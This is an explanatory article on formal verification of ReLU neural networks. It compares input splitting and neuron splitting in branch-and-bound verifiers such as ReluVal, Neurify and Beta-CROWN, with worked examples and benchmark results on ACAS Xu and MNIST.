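# Combining input splitting and neuron splitting in neural network verifiers

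## The verification problem and the two ways to split it

Neural network verification is the attempt to prove that a trained network has some property for every input in a region, whereas testing can only check inputs one at a time. The property might be that a collision-avoidance network never advises a turn when the other aircraft is far away, or that no small change to an image alters the label a classifier gives it. A program that attempts such proofs, called a verifier, produces either a proof or an input that violates the property, unless it runs out of time first.

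Calculating a network's exact outputs over a whole input region usually takes too long, so verifiers compute bounds on the outputs, which is faster. These bounds are often too loose to show whether the property holds. The verifier then splits the problem into smaller ones, where the same kind of bound is usually tighter, and computes the bounds again. It can split the input region in two, or it can split on a neuron by treating the two ways that neuron can behave as separate cases.

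### What a verifier has to prove

A feedforward network turns a list of input numbers into a list of output numbers, layer by layer. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and adds a constant to get its pre-activation, z, then applies an activation function to z. The most common activation function is the ReLU, which returns z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. A ReLU therefore has two linear pieces, called phases. It outputs z in the active phase and 0 in the inactive phase. When every ReLU's phase is fixed, the whole network is a linear function plus a constant.

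The survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2020) defines the problem as showing that, for a network f, a set of inputs X and a set of outputs Y, f(x) lies in Y whenever x lies in X. In most work on splitting, X is a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each input. A counterexample is an x in the box whose output falls outside Y. All the verifiers in the survey are sound, meaning they report a property as proved only if it holds. Some are also complete, meaning that, given enough time, they end with a correct yes or no on every problem.

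*Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2020) reduces the property to a single number by adding a final layer to the network, so that the property holds exactly when the new output is positive everywhere in the box. For a classifier, this output could be the score of the right label minus the highest score of any other label. The verifier then has to determine whether the minimum output over the box is positive. This problem is NP-hard because of the ReLUs, so no known method is fast on every case. Without them, it would be a linear program, which standard solvers handle quickly.

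Two families of test problems recur in this literature, and they differ mainly in the number of inputs. ACAS Xu comes from a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers first stored the system's advice in a lookup table of more than 2 GB, then found that 45 small networks, under 3 MB in total, could replace it. Each network has five inputs: the distance to the intruding aircraft, two angles and the two speeds. It has 300 ReLUs in six hidden layers, and five outputs that score the possible advisories, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn left or right. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score. In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz and colleagues turned the networks into a verification test with ten properties. The first requires that if the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed threshold. Their verifier took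 about four and a half days of computing to prove this for 41 of the 45 networks, and timed out on the other four.

The yearly verifier competition, VNN-COMP, now poses the same properties as 186 separate problems, with 116 seconds for each. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three verifiers solved all of them. In the same competition, a deliberately simple baseline that searches for counterexamples and computes bounds, but never splits, proved 54 of the 139 ACAS Xu properties that hold. The other 85 give a fair idea of how often a proof needs splitting, even on networks this small.

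The MNIST image tests are the opposite case. Each image shows a handwritten digit in 784 grey pixels, and each pixel is an input. Given one image and a radius ε, the verifier has to prove that every image whose pixels all lie within ε of the original gets the same label. The input box has 784 dimensions and is narrow in each of them. The 2026 competition used MNIST networks with seven layers of 250 neurons.

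### Bounding the output

A network with two neurons is enough to show how bounds work and why they fall short. Let the inputs x1 and x2 range over [-1, 1], and let

z1 = x1 + x2, z2 = x1 - x2, y = ReLU(z1) + ReLU(z2).

The property to prove is that y stays below 2.5. It holds because the maximum of y is 2. When both neurons are active, y equals 2·x1, and when only one is active, y equals that neuron's pre-activation. Neither value can exceed 2.

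The method that needs the least computation is interval arithmetic, which computes lower and upper bounds one layer at a time. Both pre-activations lie in [-2, 2], so both ReLU outputs lie in [0, 2], and y lies in [0, 4]. This range is too wide to show whether y can exceed 2.5. It is wide because interval arithmetic ignores that the two neurons share their inputs. z1 reaches 2 only at the input (1, 1) and z2 only at (1, -1), so they cannot both equal 2 for the same input.

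Linear bounds do keep that record. Instead of two numbers, each neuron gets a linear function above it and another below it, and the verifier traces these back to the inputs. Only the ReLUs stand in the way. A ReLU whose pre-activation lies in [l, u] causes no difficulty if l ≥ 0 or u ≤ 0, since it then has only one possible phase; such a neuron is stable. If l < 0 < u, it is unstable, and the verifier replaces it by a relaxation, a looser linear description that contains all its true values. The standard one has three inequalities:

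- output ≥ 0
- output ≥ z
- output ≤ u(z - l)/(u - l)

On a graph these enclose a triangle whose upper edge runs from (l, 0) to (u, u). The upper edge is furthest above the true ReLU at z = 0, where the gap is -ul/(u - l). The gap shrinks to zero as either l or u approaches zero, and both kinds of split rely on this.

In the example l = -2 and u = 2 for both neurons, so each ReLU output is at most z/2 + 1. Adding the two gives

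y ≤ (z1 + z2)/2 + 2 = x1 + 2 ≤ 3.

This is better than 4, but still above 2.5. At the input (1, 0), both pre-activations equal 1 and the true y is 2, but each upper line equals 1.5. The whole error comes from this gap of 0.5 at each neuron.

There are two common ways to use the triangle. A verifier can pass all the inequalities to a linear-programming solver, which finds the best bound they imply but is slow on large networks and hard to run on graphics processors. Alternatively, it can keep one upper line and one lower line for each unstable neuron and substitute backwards from the output until only the inputs remain, as the method CROWN does. The lower line can be αz for any slope α between 0 and 1, and the verifier can tune α. The result is a linear function over a box, and the signs of its coefficients show which corner gives the extreme value. In deeper networks, the limits l and u of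 each neuron come from the same procedure, with that neuron treated as the output. In the example, both methods give a bound of 3.

### Branch and bound

When the bound is inconclusive, the verifier splits the problem and organises the splits with branch and bound, an old optimisation technique. Bunel and colleagues used it to describe several earlier verifiers, including *Reluplex*, in one framework. For the property "y is below 2.5", it runs as follows.

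1. Put the whole problem on a list of open subproblems.
2. Take a subproblem from the list and compute an upper bound on y for it.
3. If the bound is below 2.5, discard the subproblem, since it cannot contain a counterexample.
4. Otherwise pick a concrete input from the subproblem and run the network on it. If y comes out at 2.5 or more, stop: this is a counterexample.
5. If it does not, split the subproblem in two, put both parts on the list, and return to step 2.
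6. When the list is empty, the property holds.

Step 4 needs no relaxation, because running the network once on an input shows whether it is a counterexample. If the property were that y stays below 1.5, the input (1, 0), where y is 2, would end the search immediately. The scheme does not specify which subproblem to take next, how to compute the bound, or what to split on. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) describes combining case splits with propagated bounds as the approach of most modern verifiers. The top-ranked tools in the 2026 competition follow this approach on graphics processors, bounding many subproblems at once.

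### The example by input splits

An input split cuts the box in two along one input, usually at the midpoint. Each half is also a box, so the verifier can run the same bounding method on it, and the narrower input range gives narrower pre-activation ranges and a tighter triangle at each neuron. After cutting x1 at 0, the verifier can decide the left half without further splitting, but the right half needs one more cut, at 0.5.

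| Part of the box | Range of z1 and of z2 | Upper line for each ReLU | Bound on y |
|---|---|---|---|
| whole box | [-2, 2] | z/2 + 1 | 3 |
| x1 in [-1, 0] | [-2, 1] | (z + 2)/3 | 4/3 |
| x1 in [0, 1] | [-1, 2] | 2(z + 1)/3 | 8/3 |
| x1 in [0, 0.5] | [-1, 1.5] | 0.6(z + 1) | 1.8 |
| x1 in [0.5, 1] | [-0.5, 2] | 0.8(z + 0.5) | 2.4 |

The three remaining boxes have bounds 4/3, 1.8 and 2.4. All three bounds are below 2.5, and the boxes together cover every input, so the property holds.

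The choice of which input to split matters even here. A first cut along x2 would have left both halves with a bound of 8/3, settling neither. The bounding method also matters, since plain intervals on the same three boxes give bounds of 2, 3 and 4 and would need further cuts. No neuron has become stable in any of the three boxes. The proof works because the triangles have shrunk enough for this threshold. A stricter threshold needs more cuts. Proving that y stays below 2.1 by halving x1 alone takes five, concentrated near x1 = 1.

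### The example by neuron splits

A neuron split does not change the input box and divides the subproblem by the sign of one pre-activation. In each case, the chosen ReLU has a known phase, so an exact linear expression replaces its triangle relaxation.

Split on z1 first. If z1 ≤ 0, the first neuron contributes nothing and y = ReLU(z2), which is at most 2. That case is done. If z1 ≥ 0, the first neuron contributes exactly z1, but the second still has its triangle, and

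y ≤ z1 + z2/2 + 1 = 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 1 ≤ 3.

The split has gained nothing in this half of the problem, so the verifier then splits this half on z2. If z2 ≤ 0, y equals z1, which is at most 2. If z2 ≥ 0, y equals z1 + z2 = 2·x1, which is also at most 2. All three cases have an upper bound of 2, so the property holds.

Both proofs took two splits and ended with three pieces, but the neuron proof's final bound was the true maximum, so the same proof would also work for a threshold of 2.1 or 2.001. However, its split on z1 did not improve the overall bound, and a verifier that scored this split only by its worse half would have had no reason to make it.

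### What a neuron split asks of the bounding method

A neuron split replaces a ReLU with a linear expression, which any bounding method can use. It also restricts the inputs to those where the pre-activation has the chosen sign. In the example, the condition z1 ≥ 0 cuts the square of inputs along its diagonal, leaving a triangle. A method that finds extremes at the corners of a box cannot account for such a condition. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) gives this as the reason naive neuron splits may fail to tighten linear bounds.

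This did not affect the proof above, because each maximum happened to lie at a corner that satisfied the conditions, but it does affect the lower bound on y. If both neurons are active, y = 2·x1. Every input that satisfies z1 ≥ 0 and z2 ≥ 0 has x1 ≥ 0, so y cannot be negative there. A method that ignores the two conditions minimises 2·x1 over the whole square and reports -2. Both neurons are already split, so a verifier that splits only neurons has no further splits to make. Before any split, the lower bound was 0 because ReLU outputs are never negative, so splitting has made it worse.

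One remedy is linear programming, where each split condition is just one more inequality for the solver. Many earlier verifiers worked this way and paid for it in running time. The other remedy keeps the speed of backward substitution and brings the conditions in through Lagrange multipliers, as Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, do. Take the case z1 ≥ 0 with the second neuron not yet split. Its output is at least 0, so y ≥ z1, and over the whole square z1 can fall to -2. Now choose any number β ≥ 0 and subtract β·z1. Wherever the condition z1 ≥ 0 holds, the subtracted amount is nonnegative, so the new expression is still a lower bound:

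y ≥ z1 - β·z1 = (1 - β)(x1 + x2).

The minimum of the right-hand side over the whole square is -2·|1 - β|. Setting β = 0 gives the old bound of -2, and setting β = 1 gives 0, the true minimum. The minimization is still over a box, because the multiplier β includes the condition through the coefficients.

Beta-CROWN attaches one such multiplier to every split neuron as it substitutes backwards through the layers, and improves the multipliers and the slopes α together with a few steps of gradient ascent. Any nonnegative β gives a valid bound, so the verifier can stop early without risking a false proof. Wang and colleagues prove that with the best α and β, and with the ranges [l, u] of the inner neurons held fixed, the bound equals that of the linear program with split conditions. If the method also tunes those ranges, its bound can be tighter than the linear program's.

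The multipliers also let the verifier discard empty cases. Neuron splits can produce cases that contain no input, which input splits never do. If the example had a third neuron with z3 = x1 + x2 - 1, that neuron would be unstable, since z3 ranges over [-3, 1], but the case z1 ≤ 0 and z3 ≥ 0 would be empty, because z3 is always z1 - 1. A method that ignores the conditions would keep bounding and splitting this case. With multipliers, the verifier can add β·z3 - β·z1 to any upper bound on y, because both terms are nonnegative under the conditions. Their sum is -β at every input, so the bound falls without limit as β grows, and the verifier can discard the case.

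Wang and colleagues tested their method on classifiers for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, and compared it with Fast-and-Complete, an earlier verifier that also splits neurons on graphics processors but leaves the split conditions out of its bounds. On the deepest of three networks, the average number of branches per property fell from 2,455 to 205, and the average time fell from 106 seconds to 6. On the hardest network, the number of branches rose from about 119,500 to about 509,600, presumably because the new method gets through more of them within the one-hour limit, but the share of properties that timed out fell from 17 to 6 per cent. The comparison of times is rough because the Fast-and-Complete figures come from its original report. There was also a gain on MNIST, whose images have 784 pixels. On one small convolutional network, CROWN without splitting verified 15.8 per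 cent of 1,000 images, while Beta-CROWN with neuron splits verified 72.7 per cent. A search for counterexamples had put the upper limit for any verifier at 73.2 per cent.

### Why a verifier might want both

Both kinds of split can produce too many subproblems. Halving every input once produces 32 boxes for an ACAS Xu problem and 2^784 for an MNIST image, and those boxes may still be too wide. The number of neuron splits doesn't depend on the number of inputs, but a network with N ReLUs has up to 2^N combinations of phases, as *Learning to Split* (2025) points out, or up to 2^300 for ACAS Xu. These worst-case counts favor input splits on ACAS Xu and neuron splits on images, and *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) does choose neuron splits because they work better on inputs with many dimensions. In practice, neuron splitting can need far fewer splits than the worst case.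 On ACAS Xu, Katz and colleagues often found that splitting about a tenth of the ReLUs fixed the phases of all the others. The number of subproblems depends on how many neurons are still unstable in the current subproblem, which changes as the verifier works. The full box leaves far too many to enumerate, but a small box may leave only a handful, which neuron splits can resolve exactly, so the better kind of split can change during a proof.

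## From ReluVal to Neurify: moving the split from the inputs to the neurons

In 2018 a group at Columbia University published two verifiers, ReluVal, which splits the input box, and Neurify, which mostly splits neurons. Faster tools have since replaced both. Neurify's slowest component was a linear-programming solver, which Wang and colleagues made unnecessary in 2021 with the multipliers of Beta-CROWN. A verifier built on that method, α,β-CROWN, won the 2024 competition, according to *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (Zhou, Brix and colleagues, 2025). ReluVal and Neurify are still worth studying closely because Neurify changed both the relaxation and the kind of split, and the experiments only partly separate the effects of the two changes.

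### ReluVal: formulas where possible, numbers elsewhere

Reluplex and several similar projects relied on customised constraint solvers, which were slow and hard to run in parallel. Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018) returned to interval arithmetic, which needs no solver, in *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals*. The main weakness of interval arithmetic is that it doesn't account for the inputs neurons share, and they tried to fix this.

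ReluVal therefore keeps a pair of linear formulas in the inputs for each neuron, called a symbolic interval, that bound its value from below and above. A weighted sum of neurons with exact formulas also has an exact formula, so precision is first lost at the ReLUs. An active neuron passes both formulas on unchanged, and an inactive one passes on zero. For an unstable neuron, ReluVal sets the lower formula to 0. If the upper formula can also go negative, ReluVal replaces it with its largest value, a constant. Later layers then have no record of how the neuron depends on the inputs.

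The paper's worked example is a toy steering network whose inputs are a distance x in [4, 6] and an angle y in [1, 5]. Its two hidden neurons compute 2x + 3y and x + y, and its output, the first minus the second, must not exceed 20. Plain interval arithmetic bounds the output to [0, 22]. Both neurons are always active, so ReluVal keeps their formulas, simplifies the output to x + 2y, and bounds it to [6, 16] without splitting.

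ReluVal does much worse on the two-neuron example from the previous section. Both pre-activations range over [-2, 2], so ReluVal replaces both upper formulas by 2 and gets [0, 4], the same as interval arithmetic. Splitting helps only by lowering these constant bounds or by making a neuron stable. One proof that y stays below 2.5 cuts x2 into eight strips of width 0.25, each with a bound of 2.25. That takes seven cuts, while the triangle relaxation needed two. Once both neurons are stable, the formulas are exact. For example, when x1 is in [0.5, 1] and x2 is in [0, 0.5], they add up to 2·x1, so the bound is 2.

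### How ReluVal chooses a cut

When the output range is inconclusive, ReluVal runs the network on the midpoint of the box to check whether it is a counterexample, then halves the range of one input. The union of the two halves' output ranges replaces the output range of the whole box. In the steering example, with plain intervals, cutting the angle at 3 gives [2, 16] and [6, 20], whose union [2, 20] is just narrow enough to prove the property. Cutting the distance at 5 instead gives a union of [1, 21], which is too wide.

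ReluVal uses gradients to choose which input to split. It works backwards from the output, taking the derivative of each ReLU as 1 if active, 0 if inactive, and the interval [0, 1] if unstable. This gives an interval for each input that contains the derivative of the output with respect to that input. ReluVal multiplies the largest absolute value in the interval by the width of the input's range to get a score, then halves the range of the input with the highest score. In the two-neuron example, the derivative lies in [0, 2] for x1 and in [-1, 1] for x2. Both ranges have width 2, so the scores are 4 and 2, and ReluVal would split x1.

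The same intervals sometimes make a cut unnecessary. If the derivative for some input cannot change sign, the output is monotonic in that input, and ReluVal has to check only the input's two end values. This solves the two-neuron example without a cut. The derivative for x1 is never negative, so y is largest at x1 = 1, where the pre-activations are 1 + x2 and 1 - x2. Neither is negative for any x2 in the box, so the formulas add up to exactly 2.

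Most proofs are not this easy. In an ablation against plain interval arithmetic with bisection, Wang and colleagues found that the monotonicity check saved about 17 per cent of the running time. The gradient rule saved up to 96 per cent compared with cutting the inputs in a fixed order, and the symbolic intervals saved 99.99 per cent. They also prove that the error approaches zero with repeated halving.

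On ACAS Xu, ReluVal was faster than Reluplex on all fifteen properties tested, ten from the Reluplex paper and five new ones. The average speedup was about 200 times, according to the ReluVal paper, though the two were nearly level on one of the hardest properties. ReluVal also rounds every bound outward so that floating-point errors cannot make a range too small. Reluplex lacked this protection and had reported counterexamples for two networks that don't have any.

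### Why it stalled on images

The ReluVal paper includes a preliminary test on an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 512 neurons. Out of 1,000 images, ReluVal proved 956 safe when each pixel could change by at most 1 grey level, and 721 when it could change by 2. The paper's introduction gives a success rate of 39.4 per cent over 5,000 cases, which seems to cover changes of 1 to 5. If so, ReluVal proved only 293 of the 3,000 cases with changes of 3 to 5.

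The larger number of inputs explains the drop. The width of a first-layer pre-activation range is the sum of each input's width times the size of its weight. If all inputs contribute equally, halving one of five inputs narrows the range by a tenth. Halving one of 784 narrows it by 1/1568, so narrowing it by a tenth takes 157 nested splits on different pixels. If every branch has to go that deep, there are 2^157 boxes. Real weights are uneven, and a good rule will pick the pixels that matter most, but that can't make up for a gap of this size. In later tests by the same group, ReluVal timed out on every MNIST problem with changes of 5 or more.

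### Neurify's first change: symbolic linear relaxation

Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks*, kept the formulas but changed what happens to them at an unstable neuron. Let Eq be the formula for the neuron's pre-activation, with values in [l, u]. ReluVal would use the numbers 0 and u as bounds on the ReLU's output. Neurify uses two parallel lines:

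- lower bound: u/(u - l) · Eq
- upper bound: u/(u - l) · (Eq - l)

The upper line is the top edge of the triangle from the previous section, so its maximum error is again -ul/(u - l). The lower line is αz with the slope α fixed at u/(u - l). It has the same maximum error, which occurs at both ends, Eq = l and Eq = u. ReluVal's upper bound is off by u whenever the neuron is inactive. The new maximum error is -l/(u - l) times that, or half for a symmetric range. The bounds also remain formulas in the inputs, so later layers can still cancel terms that depend on the same input.

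After the first layer with unstable neurons, a neuron's lower and upper formulas generally differ. Neurify then relaxes each formula with its own l and u, which gives a smaller maximum error than one shared range would.

The paper proves that no other lines have a smaller maximum error for a single neuron, but this doesn't guarantee a better bound on the output. As Liu and colleagues point out, the lower line can fall below zero, which a ReLU's output never does. In the two-neuron example, Neurify gets x1 ≤ y ≤ x1 + 2, so y lies in [-1, 3], while ReluVal's range was [0, 4]. The upper bound improves by 1 and the lower bound worsens by 1, so the width is unchanged.

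Wang and colleagues report that the new relaxation removes, on average, 59.64 per cent more of the overestimation than ReluVal's symbolic intervals. On three fully connected MNIST networks, its output ranges were roughly half as wide as those from plain interval arithmetic, with a width of 624 instead of 1,271 on the largest.

### Neurify's second change: directed constraint refinement

The second change replaces the input split by a neuron split. Its name is directed constraint refinement, and it works as follows.

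1. Find the unstable neurons, which the paper calls overestimated nodes. In most networks they are a small share of all the ReLUs for any given input box.
2. Rank them by how strongly the output depends on each neuron's pre-activation, using gradients computed backwards as in ReluVal. Take the top one. In the version that Liu and colleagues describe, the score is the gradient times the width of the neuron's range.
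3. Split that neuron at zero.
4. For each of the two cases, ask a linear solver whether any input in the box satisfies the sign condition and violates the property according to the relaxed formulas.
5. If neither case has such an input, the property holds.
6. If the solver does find one, run the real network on it. A true violation ends the search. Otherwise the input was a false alarm caused by the relaxation, and Neurify repeats the process with another neuron.

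The solver in step 4 takes the sign condition fully into account. The linear program stays fairly small because the formulas have already eliminated the neurons, leaving only the network's inputs as variables. Neurify still has to call the solver for every subproblem.

A poster that Wang, Pei and colleagues made for *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* has a network small enough to follow by hand. The inputs x and y lie in [0, 1], two neurons have the pre-activations 2x - 3y and x + 4y, and the output f is the sum of the two ReLUs. The property is that f is at most 5.5. The second neuron is always active. The first ranges over [-3, 2], so ReluVal would replace it by 2 and get a bound of 7. Neurify's upper line for it is 0.4·(2x - 3y + 3), which gives

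f ≤ 1.8x + 2.8y + 1.2 ≤ 5.8.

This is still too high. The maximum is at (1, 1), so a solver would return that point as the candidate, but the real network's output there is 5. After a split on the first neuron, f equals x + 4y in the inactive case, so it is at most 5. In the active case, f equals 3x + y, so it is at most 4 even without the sign condition, which completes the proof.

ReluVal could prove this too, since splitting y at 0.5 gives bounds of 5 and 5.5. With only two inputs, it doesn't matter whether the verifier splits inputs or neurons.

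The paper describes the split as if each neuron had a single formula. Neurons deeper in the network have two, a lower and an upper, so Liu and colleagues list three cases: both formulas are nonnegative, both are nonpositive, or the lower is nonpositive and the upper is nonnegative. The third case adds no relaxation error at that neuron, but it doesn't fix the neuron's phase. Once Neurify has fixed the phase of every unstable neuron, no relaxation error remains.

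### Separating the two changes on MNIST

One experiment tested the relaxation with and without the refinement on a convolutional MNIST network with 4,804 ReLUs, using 100 images and a limit of one hour per image. The table combines the undecided cases with the paper's separate breakdown of Neurify's results.

| Largest change per pixel | Undecided, relaxation alone | Undecided, with refinement | Proved safe, with refinement | Counterexamples, with refinement |
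|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 98 | 1 |
| 3 | 6 | 0 | 98 | 2 |
| 4 | 18 | 5 | 93 | 2 |
| 5 | 58 | 12 | 86 | 2 |
| 10 | 100 | 90 | 1 | 9 |
| 15 | 100 | 80 | 0 | 20 |
| 25 | 100 | 45 | 0 | 55 |

Refinement has its clearest effect at a change of 5, where it let Neurify decide 46 more images. Neurify found only two counterexamples there, so at least 44 of the 46 were proofs. At changes of 10 or more, it proved only one image safe. At a change of 25, the number of undecided images fell from 100 to 45 entirely because of counterexamples, so the drop isn't evidence that neuron splits made the bounds tight enough for proofs. The experiment compares neuron splits with no splits, so it doesn't show whether neuron splits work better than input splits.

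Wang and colleagues ran a second experiment on three fully connected MNIST networks with 48, 100 and 1,024 ReLUs. They tested the original ReluVal, a version of ReluVal with the new relaxation, and Neurify on 100 images, with changes of 1 to 10 and a limit of ten minutes per case. The new relaxation let ReluVal decide 15 per cent more cases on average, but the modified version still usually timed out on the larger changes. Neurify decided "up to 65% more cases on average compared to ReluVal". It's unclear from this wording which version of ReluVal is the baseline, or how a figure can be both an average and an upper limit.

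Even so, the improved ReluVal and Neurify share a relaxation and differ in what they split, so comparing them gives the best evidence in either paper that neuron splits work better on images. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of neuron splits, because Neurify added a linear solver at the same time. The solver provides a well-chosen candidate counterexample in every subproblem, whereas ReluVal only tries the midpoint of the box.

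Neuron splitting also has a scaling problem, because it becomes less effective as networks gain neurons. The three networks all have 784 inputs, but at a change of 10 and with an hour per image, Neurify decided all 100 images on the smallest, 83 on the middle one and 39 on the largest. The number decided also fell with size for three Android malware classifiers with 545,334 inputs each, far too many for bisection. Neurify decided 479 of 500 cases with 100 hidden neurons, 459 with 210, and 324 with 400.

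### Where Neurify kept bisection

Neurify still splits inputs when the property concerns the brightness or contrast of an image. A change in brightness adds the same amount to every pixel, so only one number varies, however many pixels there are. Neurify halves the range of that number, which splits all the pixel ranges at once. It then takes the worse of the two results.

The test case was a self-driving network with 30,000 inputs and 10,276 ReLUs. Neurify checked whether the steering angle stayed within 30 degrees of its original value, using only ten images. With brightness shifts of up to 10, it proved all ten safe. When each pixel could change independently by up to 5, it proved none safe and found counterexamples for seven. Much of this difference comes from the properties being tested, since independent changes allow far more images than a uniform shift does. But the brightness result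 does show that bisection can work with a large number of inputs if they all change together. With brightness shifts of up to 100, Neurify proved one image safe, found counterexamples for seven and timed out on two.

### The ACAS Xu speed-up, and what caused it

ACAS Xu has only five inputs, so bisecting them was feasible, but Neurify was still much faster. The times below are in seconds and cover all the networks tested for each property. A ">" means Reluplex ran out of time.

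| Property | Reluplex | ReluVal | Neurify | ReluVal time / Neurify time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | >443,561 | 14,603 | 459 | 31.8 |
| 2 | 123,420 | 117,243 | 16,492 | 7.1 |
| 3 | 35,040 | 19,019 | 601 | 31.7 |
| 4 | 13,920 | 442 | 54.6 | 8.1 |
| 5 | 23,213 | 217 | 21.4 | 10.1 |
| 6 | 220,331 | 46.6 | 1.48 | 31.5 |
| 7 | >86,400 | 9,240 | 564 | 16.4 |
| 8 | 43,200 | 40.4 | 33.2 | 1.2 |
| 9 | 116,442 | 15,640 | 921 | 17.0 |
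| 10 | 23,683 | 10.9 | 1.16 | 9.4 |
| 11 | 4,395 | 27.9 | 0.62 | 45.0 |
| 12 | 2,556 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.8 |
| 13 | >172,800 | 148 | 38.1 | 3.9 |
| 14 | >172,811 | 289 | 22.9 | 12.6 |
| 15 | 31,328 | 877 | 91.7 | 9.6 |

The speed-up over ReluVal ranges from 0.8 to 45, with a median of about 10. The one property on which Neurify was slower took both tools a fraction of a second. Wang and colleagues give the average as 20, though the ratios in their table average about 16. Total time fell by a factor of 9, from about 49 hours to a little over 5, and property 2 took up most of it for both tools. The ReluVal times come from the earlier paper, which gives its machine's core count as 16 in one place and 8 in another. Neurify ran on 8 cores, so it had no more than ReluVal.

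The headline comparison with Reluplex is less reliable. The paper describes Neurify as 5,000 times faster "on average" in the introduction, but "up to" 5,000 times faster in the results. The "up to" claim can't be right, because the ratio is nearly 149,000 for property 6 and about 20,000 for properties 10 and 12. An exact average can't be calculated, because Reluplex never finished four of the properties.

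Neuron splits seem likelier than input splits to have produced Neurify's times, but the evidence is indirect. The paper's results section attributes the gain over ReluVal to the new relaxation and doesn't mention neuron splits. But an appendix plots the solving time of 37 ACAS Xu cases against the depth of the "directed constraint refinement search tree", which suggests that Neurify was splitting neurons. Liu and colleagues also describe neuron splits as its only kind, although they leave out the brightness and contrast cases. The poster by Wang and colleagues lists the speed-ups and the address of the released code, but not the kind of split.

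Even if that is right, the speed-up can't be credited to them. The paper reports results for ReluVal with the new relaxation on MNIST but not on ACAS Xu, so the relaxation alone could account for most of the gain on ACAS Xu.

Later work makes this plausible. Rubies-Royo, Calandra and colleagues (*Fast Neural Network Verification via Shadow Prices*, 2019) kept input splits on ACAS Xu and computed bounds by linear programming on the triangle relaxation. Using a gradient rule like ReluVal's and no parallel computing, they proved property 1 for all 45 networks and properties 3 and 4 for all 42 networks tested, with a three-hour limit per network.

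They also found the gradient rule wasteful. Its bound on the gradient may be very loose, or the network may reach it only in a tiny part of the box, while the actual error comes from the unstable neurons. Their alternative uses by-products of the linear programs to estimate how each possible cut would change the neurons' ranges, and picks the cut that should leave the least relaxation error. This reduced the time on eight of the ten properties. On property 3, the number of subproblems fell from 464 to 164, and the time fell by almost two thirds. On property 8, the new rule did worse, with 245 subproblems instead of 95. With only five inputs, tighter bounds and better-chosen cuts could evidently help a good deal without splitting any neurons.

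## When each kind of splitting is sure to finish

Bunel and colleagues list both ReluVal and Neurify as complete, which would mean that each eventually reaches a correct yes or no on every problem. Neurify's neuron splits guarantee this if the verifier handles the final cases properly. ReluVal's input splits don't quite guarantee it, because some properties hold so narrowly that no finite number of splits can prove them.

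Completeness describes what the search would do without a time limit, but real runs have one. ReluVal stops after a preset number of rounds and reports a timeout, and the versions of both tools that Liu and colleagues wrote for their survey return "unknown" at a similar limit.

### Neuron splits run out of neurons

Suppose n neurons are unstable over the whole input box. Each neuron split fixes one phase, so a branch of the search has at most n splits, and there are at most 2^n final cases. In a final case, every ReLU has a known phase, so the network is a linear function plus a constant. The case covers the inputs in the box that satisfy the chosen sign conditions, which are linear inequalities, so a linear-programming solver can find the exact maximum of the output over that region. If the region is empty, the verifier discards the case. If the maximum violates the property, the input where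 it occurs is a true counterexample, because the linear function and the network agree there.

The limit of n splits on a branch depends on the verifier keeping every range it has already established. A bounding method that ignores sign conditions can give a looser bound after a split, as in the two-neuron example, where the lower bound on y went from 0 to -2. A deeper neuron that was stable could then look unstable again. The search would still end, since the network has finitely many ReLUs, but a branch might need more than n splits.

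Wang and colleagues prove a lemma for Neurify that splitting all n unstable neurons gives 2^n cases that together reproduce the network's function exactly. Their proof uses the fact that a neuron's lower and upper formulas both equal its true pre-activation if no neuron in the earlier layers is unstable. Splitting every unstable neuron leaves no unstable neurons in any of the cases, so the output has no relaxation error.

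This assumes that each split divides the inputs by the sign of the true pre-activation, but in deeper layers Neurify has only the lower and upper formulas to go by. To see the difficulty, add a neuron to the second layer of the example, with pre-activation z3 = y - 0.5. Neurify's bounds on y are x1 and x1 + 2, so it knows only that

x1 - 0.5 ≤ z3 ≤ x1 + 1.5.

With the three cases that Liu and colleagues give for such a neuron, the split turns out as follows.

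- Both formulas nonnegative: x1 ≥ 0.5, a quarter of the square, where z3 is active.
- Both formulas nonpositive: x1 ≤ -1.5, which no input satisfies.
- Lower formula nonpositive, upper formula nonnegative: x1 ≤ 0.5, the other three quarters.

In the third case, z3 can still be in either phase, since it is -0.5 at the input (0, 0) and 0.5 at (0, 1). If the verifier now removes z3 from its list of neurons to split, it can run out of neurons while z3's phase is still undecided, and the lemma no longer applies.

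The remedy is to recompute z3 once z1 and z2 have fixed phases. If both are active, z3 is exactly 2·x1 - 0.5, so its sign is a single linear condition on the inputs and an ordinary two-way split is exact. A verifier can choose phases in any order, but the guarantee holds only if, at the last level, it rebuilds every pre-activation, layer by layer, as one linear function of the inputs, imposes all the sign conditions on those functions, and solves the resulting linear program exactly.

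*Fast and Complete* (2020), the paper on the graphics-processor verifier that leaves split conditions out of its bounds, proves completeness along these lines. A bad bound on a case that contains no input can block the proof, so a linear program has to find and remove the empty cases. The linear program also has to optimise the output under the split conditions, because ignoring them can loosen the bound on a case that does contain inputs, like the one with both neurons active in the example.

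Beta-CROWN, by Wang and colleagues, also relies on splitting every unstable neuron to be complete. Its few steps of gradient ascent may stop just short of the best multipliers, but an exact solver can settle any fully split case that remains unresolved.

### Input splits close in on the answer

The argument for bisection doesn't involve phases. A function is Lipschitz if there is a constant L such that changing the input by some amount changes the output by at most L times that amount. ReLU networks have this property, and so do the interval bounds on them, since a weighted sum multiplies widths by a fixed factor and a ReLU never widens an interval. For ReluVal, Wang and colleagues divide the range of every input into N equal parts and take the union of the output ranges of the small boxes. They show that this union is too wide by at most

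2L·w/N,

where w is the width of the input box. (The paper's formula for the union lists only the N boxes along the diagonal of the grid. The argument needs all N^d of them, where d is the number of inputs.)

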